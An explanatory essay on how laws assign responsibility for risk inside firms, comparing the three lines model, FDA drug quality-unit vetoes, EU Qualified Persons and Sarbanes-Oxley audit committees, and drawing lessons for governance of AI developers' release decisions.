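# How laws assign responsibility for risk inside firms, from drug makers and banks to AI developers

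## What it means for a law to assign a risk inside a firm

Most safety and financial laws prohibit a harm and let the firm decide how to organize itself. A smaller group of laws gives a particular officer, committee or department within the firm a job, such as approving each batch of a medicine or choosing the outside auditor. Such rules have applied to US drug makers since the 1960s, to companies listed on US stock exchanges since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and to large US banks since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers and regulators began to write them for developers of artificial intelligence (AI).

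Suppose that an AI developer has finished training a model, and its safety staff test whether the model can help a user break into computer networks. They conclude that it is too dangerous to release. The head of product disagrees, because the test ran without the filters that customers will face and the target was easier to break into than a real company's network. Both readings are defensible. Another round of testing would take six weeks, and a competitor is about to launch. If nobody has settled beforehand who decides, the decision will probably fall to whoever controls the release or has the chief executive's confidence. The question is whether a law can settle who decides instead.

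### Owning a risk and being able to stop it

Risk managers use separate terms for the roles people in a firm can have in handling a risk. The owner of a risk must manage it and answer for the result, and firms usually give that duty to the people whose work creates the risk. The board of directors, or a board committee, provides oversight by supervising how executives manage the risk. Staff who do not run the business provide independent monitoring by measuring the risk and challenging the people who run the business. Internal or external auditors provide assurance by checking that the controls exist and work. A person or body holds a veto if it can stop a product or decision and executives cannot lawfully override the refusal.

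The three lines model, the standard scheme for dividing risk work inside a company, covers ownership, oversight, monitoring and assurance, but not the veto. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, published its version in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", revised it and dropped "of defense" from the name in 2020, and updated the text in 2024. The idea is older, and its origin is unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates the first explicit mention to about 2003 and its popularity to the years after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

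A bank loan shows how the model works. A property company asks a bank for $40 million to build an office block. The board has already set the bank's risk appetite, which includes capping commercial property at a fifth of all lending. The lending department is the first line. Its staff study the borrower's accounts, set the interest rate, decide what security to take, make the loan, and answer for the loss if the borrower defaults. The risk department is the second line. An analyst there checks that the loan fits under the cap, tests its assumptions, and concludes that the rent forecast is too optimistic. She reports this in writing to the head of lending and to her own superior, the chief risk officer. Internal audit is the third line. Some months later, auditors sample loan files, including this one, and look for evidence that the analyst reviewed the loan and that someone responded to her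 review. They report to both the board and management. They take no part in the decision to lend because, according to the IIA, internal audit keeps its independence by staying out of management's decisions.

The analyst and the head of lending still disagree about the rents, and the model doesn't give the analyst the final decision. The IIA assigns her department "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" and leaves the responsibility for managing risk with the business. The head of lending may listen to her and make the loan anyway. She can take the matter to the chief risk officer, who can take it to the chief executive or, if the bank has set up such a reporting line, to the board. A bank's credit policy can go further and require the chief risk officer's signature on every loan above $25 million. That comes close to a veto, but the executives who wrote the policy can also waive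 it, unless a law prevents them from doing so.

The person who owns a risk and the person who wants to stop it are often different people, and the owner has more power over the decision. The head of lending can refuse a loan at any time, but he also has the most to gain from making it. Schuett collects critics' objections to the model on this point, mostly from experience in banking: firms have rewarded business staff more for profit than for caution, risk staff are too close to business staff and often know less about the product, and a risk department may not realize that it sees only what the business chooses to show it. The last objection applies directly to AI developers, where safety staff need access to the AI model, and computing time to test it, before they can object to anything.

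Job titles don't reliably show who holds which power. In Schuett's example, the same legal and compliance team belongs to the first line if it is responsible for making sure that the company obeys the law, and to the second if it only writes opinions and has no power to decide. Schuett was writing about AI companies, and he assigned ownership of AI risk to research leads and product managers, and above them to executives such as the chief technology officer. He noted that technical safety teams rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he advised companies against giving them second-line duties. As of December 2022, he could find no AI company that had adopted the model, based on public information.

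By 2025 the model had entered European regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, lists four responsibilities that a company should assign: oversight, ownership, "support and monitoring", and assurance. The Commission gives the head of research and the head of product as examples of suitable owners. Monitoring goes to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. Under this arrangement, the head of product in the opening dispute owns the risk, and the safety staff, if they work for the monitoring executive, support and monitor him. The list does not include the power to block a release over the owner's objection.

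Many companies have adopted the three lines model, but there is little evidence that it works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent of whom said their organization followed the model, and a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, where the share was 88 percent overall and 96 percent among financial institutions. The true shares are probably lower, because both surveys asked auditors, whose own association promotes the model, and at least one left out respondents who had not heard of it. Schuett found no good study of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest was a survey of heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but it covered only internal audit and measured perceptions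 of risk. A legislator who writes the three lines into law is therefore adopting a common practice whose effectiveness is unknown.

### How a rule reaches the firm

Rules about who does what inside a company take several legal forms, and the form determines which companies must obey and what happens if they don't. A statute is an act of a legislature. It binds everyone it covers and is slow to change. An agency rule comes from a regulator that a statute has authorized to make it. It is equally binding and usually more detailed, which is why the day-to-day duties of a drug maker's quality staff appear in regulations and hardly at all in the underlying statute. A listing standard is a condition that a stock exchange sets for trading a company's shares. The exchange can delist a company that breaks it, but this penalty can't reach a company with no listed shares. Legislators sometimes combine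 these forms, as in 2002, when Congress ordered the securities regulator to make the exchanges require audit committees.

A code of practice is weaker because it describes one accepted way to meet a legal duty, and companies may choose another. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider of general-purpose models may sign the code or show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The duties applied from August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was to start enforcing them a year later. An AI developer that dislikes how the code divides responsibilities can therefore decline to sign it but must still meet the duties.

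Finally, a government can make an enforceable agreement with one firm, as two US states did with OpenAI over its safety committee. Such an agreement can set details that no legislature would write for a whole industry, such as the powers of a particular committee, but it does not bind the firm's competitors.

What a law requires matters as much as its legal form. A named-function mandate requires a firm to have a particular internal function and gives that function a stated duty or power. A disclosure mandate requires the firm to publish or report how it governs a risk but lets the firm choose the arrangement. The AI developer in the opening dispute could satisfy a pure disclosure mandate by publishing an accurate page saying, in effect, that the head of product decides. It would not have to change that arrangement, although investors, journalists and its own employees could then criticize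 the company for it. Under a named-function mandate, the company would have to create a role or empower someone, even if it preferred not to.

Real instruments mix duties to disclose how responsibility is allocated with duties to allocate it. Under the European code, a company must allocate responsibility for severe risks across its board, executives, operational teams and any auditors, and describe that allocation in the safety framework it reports to the EU's AI Office. But it makes the allocation "as suitable for" its own structure, which leaves it a good deal of discretion.

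### Settled on paper, settled in practice

If a law gave the safety staff the last word, that would be a formal settlement, meaning that the law states which function holds the power. A practical settlement exists when that function actually makes the decision while others in the firm disagree.

Legal power over a decision and actual influence over it can exist separately. A bank may require its chief risk officer's signature on every large loan, but the officer may sign them all because the head of lending brings in the profits and the chief executive sets both their bonuses. An adviser with no legal power may get her way every time because the chief executive once ignored her and regretted it.

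In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described a similar gap in the rivalry between occupations. An occupation can win control of work in law, in public opinion or in the workplace, and winning it in one does not guarantee winning it in the others. The analyst at the bank has what Abbott called "advisory jurisdiction", because the analyst may comment on a decision and perhaps soften it but does not make it. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists this as the weakest form of control in Abbott's scheme.

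A law that creates a new function inside a firm reverses the order in which occupations usually establish themselves. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, applied Abbott's theory to the contest between lawyers and accountants. He argues that an occupation usually starts in the workplace by doing the work, then seeks public support, and asks the legislature for recognition last. Psychologists, for example, began by administering tests, then argued in the universities for a larger part in treatment, and only later won official recognition as independent providers. An officer whose job is created by law has the title before her colleagues are used to deferring to her, and must establish her authority in the workplace afterward. Nnona adds that workplaces have far more gray areas than professions acknowledge, so the old decision-makers have plenty of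 room to carry on.

Outsiders cannot easily see whose judgment about risk prevails inside a firm. When the safety staff and the head of product agree, nobody learns which of them would have won a dispute, and companies seldom publish their internal disagreements. Most of the evidence comes from inspections, enforcement cases, surveys of risk and safety staff, and inquiries into disasters, so it leans toward failure. A bank collapse can lead to a public inquiry report of several hundred pages, while a bad loan that a risk officer stopped is recorded in an internal memo. Accounts of disasters can therefore show how these staff lose disputes, but not how often they lose them.

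### Five questions for every regime

Drug, audit, bank and AI rules use different terms, and a committee "responsible for safety" may have a great deal of power or almost none. We can compare the rules by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Whom does the text name? It may be a particular post, a committee with conditions on its membership, or just "the company". The looser the wording, the easier it is for executives to pick someone agreeable or to keep the job themselves.

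2. What may they decide? A right to refuse a release differs from a right to be heard before it, and both differ from a duty to write a report afterward.

3. Who appoints, pays and removes them? Under the IIA's model the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the auditor with no managers in the room. Risk staff have less protection. The IIA accepts that a chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and notes that some financial regulators require it, yet it holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting line. An officer who must refuse the chief executive on Monday and negotiate a salary with him on Friday is in a weak position even with a statute behind her.

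4. Against what standard do they judge? Quality staff at a drug maker can compare a batch with a written specification. The safety staff in the opening dispute have a test result that two competent people read in opposite ways. Under the European code each company writes its own criteria for when a severe risk is acceptable, so the people who want to release a model may have helped to draft the standard that it must meet. A vague standard weakens even a strong veto, because every refusal becomes an argument about judgment.

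5. What happens to the firm if executives ignore them? The product may become illegal to sell, or the regulator may impose a fine. An exchange may delist the shares. The firm may have to disclose the disagreement, or there may be no consequence at all, in which case a head of product with a launch date has little reason to wait for the safety staff's answer.

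## Quality units in drug manufacturing, 1962 to today

A US drug maker must have a quality control unit, and if that unit rejects a batch of medicine, nobody else in the company may lawfully ship it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The best-known amendment made companies prove that a drug works before they sell it. Another classified a drug as "adulterated" unless its maker followed "current good manufacturing practice", but did not mention a quality control unit by name. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to inspect every producer at least once every two years, according to a summary of the law by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

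Congress let the FDA define good practice. The agency published its first rules on June 20, 1963, and made major revisions in 1971 and 1978, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1996). Drug makers still work under the 1978 version, with amendments. The FDA proposed that version in 1976 and received about 2,000 pages of comments from 168 respondents, many of them manufacturers. It answered them point by point in the preamble to its *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, which records companies' objections to an internal veto and the agency's replies.

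Some companies wanted the rules to be guidance only. The FDA made them binding, mostly so that it would not have to bring expert witnesses to every trial to prove what good practice was.

### A veto in four paragraphs

The current text of the rules' *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* sets out the quality unit's powers in four short paragraphs. It appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

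Paragraph (a) gives the unit its veto, "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, closures, packaging, labels, half-finished material and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records to make sure that there were no errors or that any errors were fully investigated. A company that hires another firm to make its tablets keeps the duty to approve or reject them. Some commenters wanted the contractor to release the drug if a certificate of analysis showed that it met the specifications, but the FDA replied that the decision "must rest with the owner of the drug product".

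Under paragraph (b), the unit must have access to adequate laboratories, but the company can use a competent outside laboratory instead of owning one. This matters because a unit that can't get its own measurements has to rely on the production department's.

Paragraph (c) requires the unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Otherwise, production managers could get around the unit's veto by widening a limit until a failed batch passed. The unit doesn't have to write these documents itself, because the FDA accepted that engineers or a committee might know more and could draft them. Operators may also make small adjustments to equipment without asking the unit, provided that it has reviewed the procedure for making them.

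The FDA has since applied paragraph (c) to documents written with software. *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, from the consultancy The FDA Group, describes a manufacturer that told investigators its AI agent's output had never mentioned that process validation was required. The FDA responded that a person from the quality unit must review and clear anything such an agent produces.

Paragraph (d) requires the company to put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and to follow them. The FDA added the words about following them in 1978 for consistency with other sections. FDA investigators now cite this paragraph more often than any other drug manufacturing rule.

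The agency's separate rule for medical gases, eCFR's *§ 213.22 Responsibilities of quality unit*, gives a "quality unit" the same responsibility and authority to approve or reject.

### Companies' objections and the FDA's answers

Several commenters asked the FDA to replace "approval" and "rejection" with softer words such as "evaluation" or "disposition". A unit that could only evaluate a batch would be unable to stop someone else from shipping it. The FDA kept the original words but explained that rejection only bars the company from using the material for its intended purpose. The company may still rework the material, return it to the supplier or use it for something else.

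Other companies argued that the section interfered with management's right to organize the firm. They said scientists and engineers already did much of the work the FDA was assigning to the unit, and did it better. The FDA partly conceded, changing the definition of the unit so that it would "be responsible for" quality control duties but no longer have to "perform" them. Management could divide the work as it liked, so long as an identifiable person or unit held the responsibilities in the rule. In a very small firm, one person could be the whole unit.

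One commenter had the opposite worry, that the rules seemed to let management place the quality unit under another department, even production, which the commenter called a conflict of interest. The FDA disagreed. It wrote that the rules gave the unit final responsibility for certain actions and did not subordinate its authority to anyone, but that they did "not dictate the organizational structure of a firm".

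Section 211.22 prevents a plant manager from releasing a batch that the head of quality has rejected, but it doesn't specify who appoints her, sets her pay or can dismiss her. A drug company can comply with the section even if she reports to a plant manager who writes her performance review and whose bonus depends on output.

The FDA also declined to require internal audits. One of its employees had proposed that companies inspect themselves, and the agency liked the idea but thought nobody had yet defined or tested what a good program should contain. In terms of the three lines model, the 1978 rule gave the quality unit, a second-line function, a veto and let companies decide whether to have a third line, internal audit. The model does not give the second line a veto.

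### One batch from the first test to release

Suppose a company makes 400,000 blood-pressure tablets. The specification, which the quality unit approved long before, requires each sample to contain 95 to 105 percent of the labeled amount of the active ingredient.

The quality unit's work starts before production. When the ingredients arrive, the unit holds them until someone has sampled and tested them, including at least one test to confirm each ingredient's identity. Production staff then mix, press and coat the tablets and record each step, and a second person checks the steps where human judgment could go wrong. Some commenters in the 1970s feared this checking would hurt morale. The FDA thought most employees would accept it if managers explained its purpose.

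Next, the laboratory tests the finished tablets for identity and strength, and for harmful microorganisms where the product requires it. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* also requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records, so a batch that passes every laboratory test can still be held because an operator skipped a cleaning step.

Suppose one sample of the tablets comes back at 91 percent. Section 211.192 requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy or failure to meet a specification, even if the company has already shipped the batch. The laboratory first looks for a mistake of its own, such as a wrong dilution or a badly calibrated instrument. If it can show that it made one, it may discard the result as invalid and test again. If it finds no mistake, the investigation moves to the factory floor. The powder may have mixed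 unevenly, for example, in which case other batches from the same mixer may have the same fault and the investigation must cover them too. The company must record its conclusions and what it did about them.

The production manager has a good deal of influence up to this point. He knows the equipment, can propose an explanation for the fault, and can argue that it affects only the first few thousand tablets. He can also ask to reprocess the batch or widen the specification, but either change needs the quality unit's approval. If the batch still fails, the unit must reject it, and neither he nor the chief executive may lawfully sell it as it is.

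The quality unit can veto a batch, but section 211.22 does not require the company to sell a batch the unit has approved, so executives who are more cautious than their quality staff can still hold it back.

The quality unit also judges results against limits set before testing, an advantage that safety staff at an AI developer usually lack. If the limits are 95 to 105 percent and the result is 91, the production manager can't easily claim that it is within them, so pressure to change the outcome tends to focus on whether the measurement was accurate.

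### Testing until the batch passes

Suppose a batch is too weak, but measurement error gives any single test a 30 percent chance of passing it. If the company tests once, it will probably catch the fault. If it tests up to five times and accepts the batch as soon as one result passes, the chance of approval rises to 83 percent (one minus 0.7 to the fifth power), even though the quality unit still has its veto and the specification hasn't changed.

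*United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993) was largely about retesting drug batches that had failed. Barr made generic drugs in New York and New Jersey. After several inspections, the government asked a federal court in New Jersey for an injunction, arguing among other things that Barr retested failing batches and released them without finding out why they had failed. Judge Alfred Wolin agreed with much of the government's case. He ruled that a company could not throw out a failing result merely because later results were better. It had to investigate first, and it could set the result aside if it showed that the laboratory had made an error. It also could not keep retesting until it got the result it wanted. The judge was wary of averages too, since a failing result and a comfortably passing one can average out to a pass.

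The FDA did not get everything it had asked for. Wolin did not treat every failing result as proof of a bad batch, and he set no universal limit on retests, because the right number depends on the product and the problem. The regulations were too general to settle such details, so he relied heavily on expert witnesses from both sides, which the FDA had hoped to avoid when it made the regulations binding in 1978.

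In *Barr*, the laboratory itself did the retesting, and a quality unit normally gets its evidence from a laboratory. If the company's testing procedure produced a pass, nobody had to overrule the quality staff. A law that gives a unit inside a firm a veto therefore also has to control how that unit reaches its findings. In drug manufacturing, much of that control came from a court fifteen years after the rule.

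Companies still retest products to try to get passing results. The trade press article *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes an FDA letter to Spa De Soleil, a California maker of skin products. Between May 2024 and July 2025, the company failed to properly investigate 51 results that were outside its limits. It also took new samples and repeated microbial tests to try to get products to pass.

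### Adulterated without a defect

If a company ships a batch that its quality unit rejected, the government does not have to prove that the tablets were defective. A drug is legally adulterated if the company did not follow good manufacturing practice in making it, and selling an adulterated drug is illegal. Companies objected to this in the 1970s, and some asked that individuals be liable only when a drug was contaminated. The FDA answered that Congress had left out that requirement to give the public the most protection.

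The rule means the government doesn't have to prove that a drug is defective, which it would often fail to do. Most tablets from a badly run factory are probably fine, and a contaminated one may leave no trace once a patient has swallowed it. The rule also protects the quality unit inside the company, because a production manager's claim that there is nothing wrong with the product makes no legal difference, even if it is true.

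The government can ask a court to seize the drugs, stop the company from making them or convict those responsible. More often, the FDA starts with a warning letter, which carries no direct penalty but can be expensive. In *Signature Formulations, LLC MARCS-CMS 718093* (2026), a letter to an Arizona manufacturer, the FDA listed some possible consequences: it may withhold approval of new drug applications that name the factory, it may refuse export certificates, and other federal agencies may decline to award contracts.

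Managers can also be personally liable, under a precedent set by the case of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to Park about both. When inspectors returned to Baltimore in 1972, conditions had improved, but they still found signs of rodents. Park said that he had passed the problem to the responsible subordinates and could not have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

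In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. The government had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. It did not have to show that he had intended the violation or taken part in it. Park could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it. The Court had taken a similar view in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned the head of a drug company. The FDA cited both cases in 1978 in replying to companies that had asked it to limit liability to people who had knowingly broken the law.

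The law allows up to a year in prison for a first offense of this kind, which would worry a chief executive more than a $250 fine. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after a salmonella outbreak, although neither had admitted knowing the eggs were contaminated.

Under the *Park* doctrine, an executive who has the power to stop the sale of a doubtful batch cannot protect himself by delegating the decision to the head of quality. She can tell him this if he presses her to release it. The doctrine also exposes her to liability, because she has the authority to prevent the violation by rejecting the batch, and pressure from him is not much of a defense if she signs.

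### When the unit has the power but does not stop the batch

FDA's *Inspection Observations* counts how often investigators cite each rule on Form 483, the list of possible violations they give a company after an inspection. As of July 2026, the latest year listed was fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, an analysis of the data by the trade site GMP Insiders, found 2,837 drug citations. Investigators cited section 211.22(d) most often, 243 times, followed by section 211.192, on investigating failures, with 164.

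Both numbers were higher than in fiscal 2024, when they were 184 and 116, according to FDA investigator Simone Pitts, as reported in *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* (Eglovitch, 2026). But the FDA was also inspecting more factories. Its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* lists 972 drug quality inspections in 2024 and 1,248 in 2025, so investigators cited paragraph (d) about 19 times per 100 inspections in both years. The rate is rough, because the citation counts leave out forms that investigators prepared by hand and may not cover exactly the same inspections, but it gives little reason to think that quality units suddenly got worse.

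The counts are also weaker evidence about the veto than they look, because paragraph (d) is about written procedures. An investigator may cite it because executives ignored the quality unit, or because the unit never wrote down how it handles complaints. Warning letters that cite the unit's authority and basic responsibilities are a closer measure. Bioprocess Online (2025) counted 54 such citations in that year's letters, under section 211.22 generally and its first two paragraphs. Even these citations do not show whether the unit objected and was overruled or never objected.

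In August 2026 the FDA wrote to the chief executive of K.C. Pharmaceuticals, a California maker of sterile over-the-counter drugs. Companies test a sterile filling line with a "media fill", in which they run nutrient broth through the line in place of the drug and check whether microbes grow in it. According to FDA's *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc. MARCS-CMS 729870* (2026), K.C.'s media fills failed in June, September and November 2024, and the company kept making and releasing sterile products. Investigators saw operators lean their upper bodies into the protected filling area. The company had also based its complaint investigations on which client was complaining, when it should have considered how serious the complaint was.

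The FDA had sent K.C. a warning letter in 2023 and met the company in January 2025. The agency now concluded that the quality unit "is not able to fully exercise its authority and/or responsibilities", according to the letter quoted in *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. In February 2026 K.C. began recalling products it had made between March and November 2024. It also promised better procedures for quality staff to raise problems with their superiors, and a consultant to oversee the unit for six months.

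When the FDA objected that Signature Formulations, the Arizona company, released products without adequate testing, the company replied that it did not make drugs. It made some products on equipment that it also used for a potent ingredient, and in December 2025 it recalled a children's toothpaste and a mouthwash because they might contain hormones. In the January 2026 letter, the FDA wrote that the quality unit was "not enabled to exercise proper authority", had not done enough to carry out its duties, or both. The agency had cited similar violations in 2018.

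The FDA can see that a unit failed to stop a product, and it can infer that something is wrong with the unit's position in the company. But the "and/or" in both letters leaves open whether executives held the unit back or the unit did its job badly. The remedy the FDA demands covers both possibilities. Signature had to produce a plan to give the unit "the authority and resources to effectively function", although the unit had legal authority all along.

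Open overrides are rarer in these accounts, but there is one from 2024 at Wittman Pharma in Florida, where FDA investigators looked into tablets that had changed color. Management had gone around the quality unit and reclassified the problem as "minor", which removed the need to look for a cause, according to *Management circumvents Quality Department in Deviation Classification*, a trade summary of the FDA's letter. The reclassification meant that the question of rejecting the tablets might never come up, much as Barr's retests had removed the failing result.

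Sometimes the quality unit itself approves drugs it should reject. International Medication Systems, a California company, makes epinephrine injections. A test plate beside its sterile filling area grew a mass of bacteria and contained numerous insect larvae. The company released the lot, suggesting that insects had got into the sealed plates. The FDA called this theory unsubstantiated and, Eglovitch reports, blamed the quality unit for failing to reject the lot. Without records of what the staff said to each other, an outsider can't tell whether they believed the insect theory or accepted it because that was easier than rejecting the lot.

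These cases show several ways a company can get around a veto without openly breaking it, but not how often that happens. The FDA inspects many factories because it suspects trouble, and it doesn't publish a list of batches that quality staff rejected and executives wrote off. Thousands of factories supply the US market, and rejecting a batch is routine enough that nobody outside hears about it. The legal veto probably settles most of those decisions, especially when they depend on a clear number. It is less reliable when staff must judge whether an explanation is good enough, or when the company has stopped producing the evidence they would need to act.

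### A named person in Europe

One commenter on the FDA's 1976 proposal suggested that the US rules require particular individuals to certify that specifications and controls were adequate. The FDA declined in 1978 because the quality unit already had that responsibility and, in its view, management should decide which person did what.

A 1975 European directive made an individual, called the Qualified Person, responsible for certifying each batch, rather than a quality unit. The EU's later code on human medicines, Directive 2001/83/EC, kept the role. Every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. The role usually requires a university degree in pharmacy, chemistry, medicine or a related subject and at least two years of practical experience in drug manufacturing. Before a company sells a batch, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company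 made and tested it according to the law and the drug's marketing authorization. The Qualified Person can rely on colleagues' work, including tests, but cannot delegate certification to anyone who lacks the qualification.

US regulators check that a quality department has the right powers and procedures, and European regulators can also identify a named person responsible. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting the job. This gives the person a reason to refuse a doubtful batch, and one they can cite to a manager pressing for a signature, because signing could end a career they could otherwise continue at another company. European manufacturing guidance also requires the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other, which rules out the arrangement the commenter feared a US company could adopt, with one reporting to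 the other.

The Qualified Person still usually works for the company and can be dismissed. An owner with the right qualifications may even fill the role, which removes the separation between owner and Qualified Person. But a company that replaces its Qualified Person unexpectedly must tell the authority immediately. Section 211.22 does not require a US company to tell the FDA when it replaces its head of quality, even if it does so because that person rejects too many batches.

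## Audit committees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 to today

Almost every company listed on a US stock exchange must have an audit committee of independent directors, and that committee must choose the outside firm that audits the company's accounts. Congress imposed these requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002. Shakespeare, in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Five Years On*, describes the Act as a response to a year of corporate scandals that included the bankruptcies of the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom.

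The Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses who hires, pays and dismisses the person doing the checking, a weak point that section 211.22 did not address for drug makers' quality staff. Unlike a drug maker's quality unit, an audit committee cannot stop a product.

### Executives who hired their own auditor

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair. Investors want that opinion because executives have reasons to overstate profits. Before 2002, those executives usually picked the audit firm, negotiated its fee and decided whether to rehire it. They could also buy tax and consulting work from the same firm, so an audit partner who challenged the accounts risked losing the firm both kinds of income. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

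Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December.

Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom and reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan. In 2002 her team found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments, which inflated its profits. Sullivan asked her to postpone the work. She went to the chairman of the audit committee instead, and the board fired Sullivan.

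Both companies had audit committees because the stock exchanges already required them. But a committee could meet a few times a year and leave oversight of the auditor to the chief financial officer.

### What the committee controls

Section 301 of the Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, to bar stock exchanges from listing companies that lacked a proper audit committee. The SEC did so in April 2003 with Rule 10A-3, which it explained in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. The rule's text is in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Listing standards relating to audit committees*. The SEC last amended the rule in January 2008, and it was unchanged as of June 16, 2026.

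Every audit committee member must be an independent director. Members may not accept any consulting or advisory fee from the company, and the ban also covers fees paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm or bank where the member is a partner or executive. Nor may a member be an "affiliated person", such as someone who controls the company. Members may receive pay for serving on the board and a fixed pension for past work at the company. The test covers money and control but not friendship, so a longtime friend of the chief executive can pass it.

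The audit committee must be directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor, who must report directly to the committee. Its oversight includes the "resolution of disagreements between management and the auditor regarding financial reporting". Few legal texts are so explicit about who must resolve an internal dispute.

The committee must also set up a way to receive complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. A clerk who is told to record an expense as an investment can then report this to the directors without going through the chief financial officer.

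Executives also cannot withhold money from the committee. It may hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and it decides how much the company must pay for them, for the auditor and for the committee's running costs. A drug maker's quality unit has no similar power to set its own budget.

Shareholders may still vote on the auditor where company law or the company's own documents provide for it, because the rule concerns only "the assignment of responsibility as between the audit committee and management". If the company recommends an auditor to shareholders, the committee must make the recommendation.

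The penalty for breaking the rule is delisting. If an executive officer learns of a serious breach, the company must promptly notify the exchange, which must give it a chance to fix the problem before removing its shares. Delisting would hurt the shareholders the rule is meant to protect, so exchanges have good reason to prefer a fix. Exchanges can also check who sits on a committee much more easily than whether its members made up their own minds, so they have little basis for acting against a committee that has every required power but always follows the finance chief's advice.

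Suppose a software company signs a three-year service contract for $30 million in January. The finance chief wants to count all $30 million as revenue this year. The auditor thinks the company earns the money as it delivers the service, so only $10 million belongs in this year's accounts. Before the Act, the finance chief could hint that he might look for another audit firm. Rule 10A-3 gives the choice of audit firm to the audit committee, which can also hear both sides of the dispute and tell him to report $10 million.

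If the audit committee sides with an executive in a dispute with the auditor, the committee can decide what the company will report, but the auditor still doesn't have to approve the accounts. The committee can replace the auditor, but the company must then tell the SEC within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor, which makes it awkward to dismiss one for being strict.

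The company still pays its auditor, however. The Act changed who inside the company controls the payment. Some recent proposals go further and would have the state assign auditors to AI developers.

### Signatures, controls and internal audit

Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief each to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no important falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving management.

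A separate section makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it is false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in connection with the fraud. Unlike the offense in John Park's case, this crime depends on what the executive knew. Even so, the auditors interviewed for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2010) thought that certification had made financial reporting more honest.

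Section 404 covers a company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that the employee who approves a supplier may not also pay it. Management must assess each year whether these controls work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from this second requirement in 2010, after years of complaints about the cost.

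The New York Stock Exchange went further than the Act. Sweeney and Vallario, writing in the *Journal of Accountancy* after the scandals, told accountants to prepare for the exchange's proposed governance rules. The final rules require every listed company to have an internal audit function that assesses its risk management and controls for both management and the audit committee. A company may outsource this work, but not to the firm that audits its accounts. The committee must also meet the internal auditors separately from management. Nasdaq proposed an internal audit requirement in 2013 and withdrew it.

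The New York exchange thus required the third line that the FDA had declined to require of drug makers in 1978. But it did not give the committee the power to hire and dismiss the head of internal audit, which the IIA's model would. Even so, internal auditors' responsibilities and status seem to have improved. The 22 experienced directors of US companies interviewed for *The effectiveness of SOX regulation* (Cohen, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) reported a substantial improvement in both.

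### Who chooses the auditor

Researchers have mostly studied the committee's power to appoint the auditor by asking the people involved, and the answers agree to a surprising degree.

*How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013) describes in detail how one company invited audit firms to bid for its audit. The partner in charge of the audit was due to rotate off, and the company used the occasion to consider other firms. By law the choice belonged to the audit committee, but the bidders directed their efforts at management, repeatedly stressing how responsive and committed to the executives they would be. The committee then delegated the decision to management, and the company changed firms.

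One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show that the law can lose its effect without anyone defying the committee. The executives know the accounts, will work with the auditor every week, and can organize the bidding. A director who attends a handful of meetings a year has an obvious reason to ask them which firm they prefer. The bidders understand this too, and aim their pitches at the executives.

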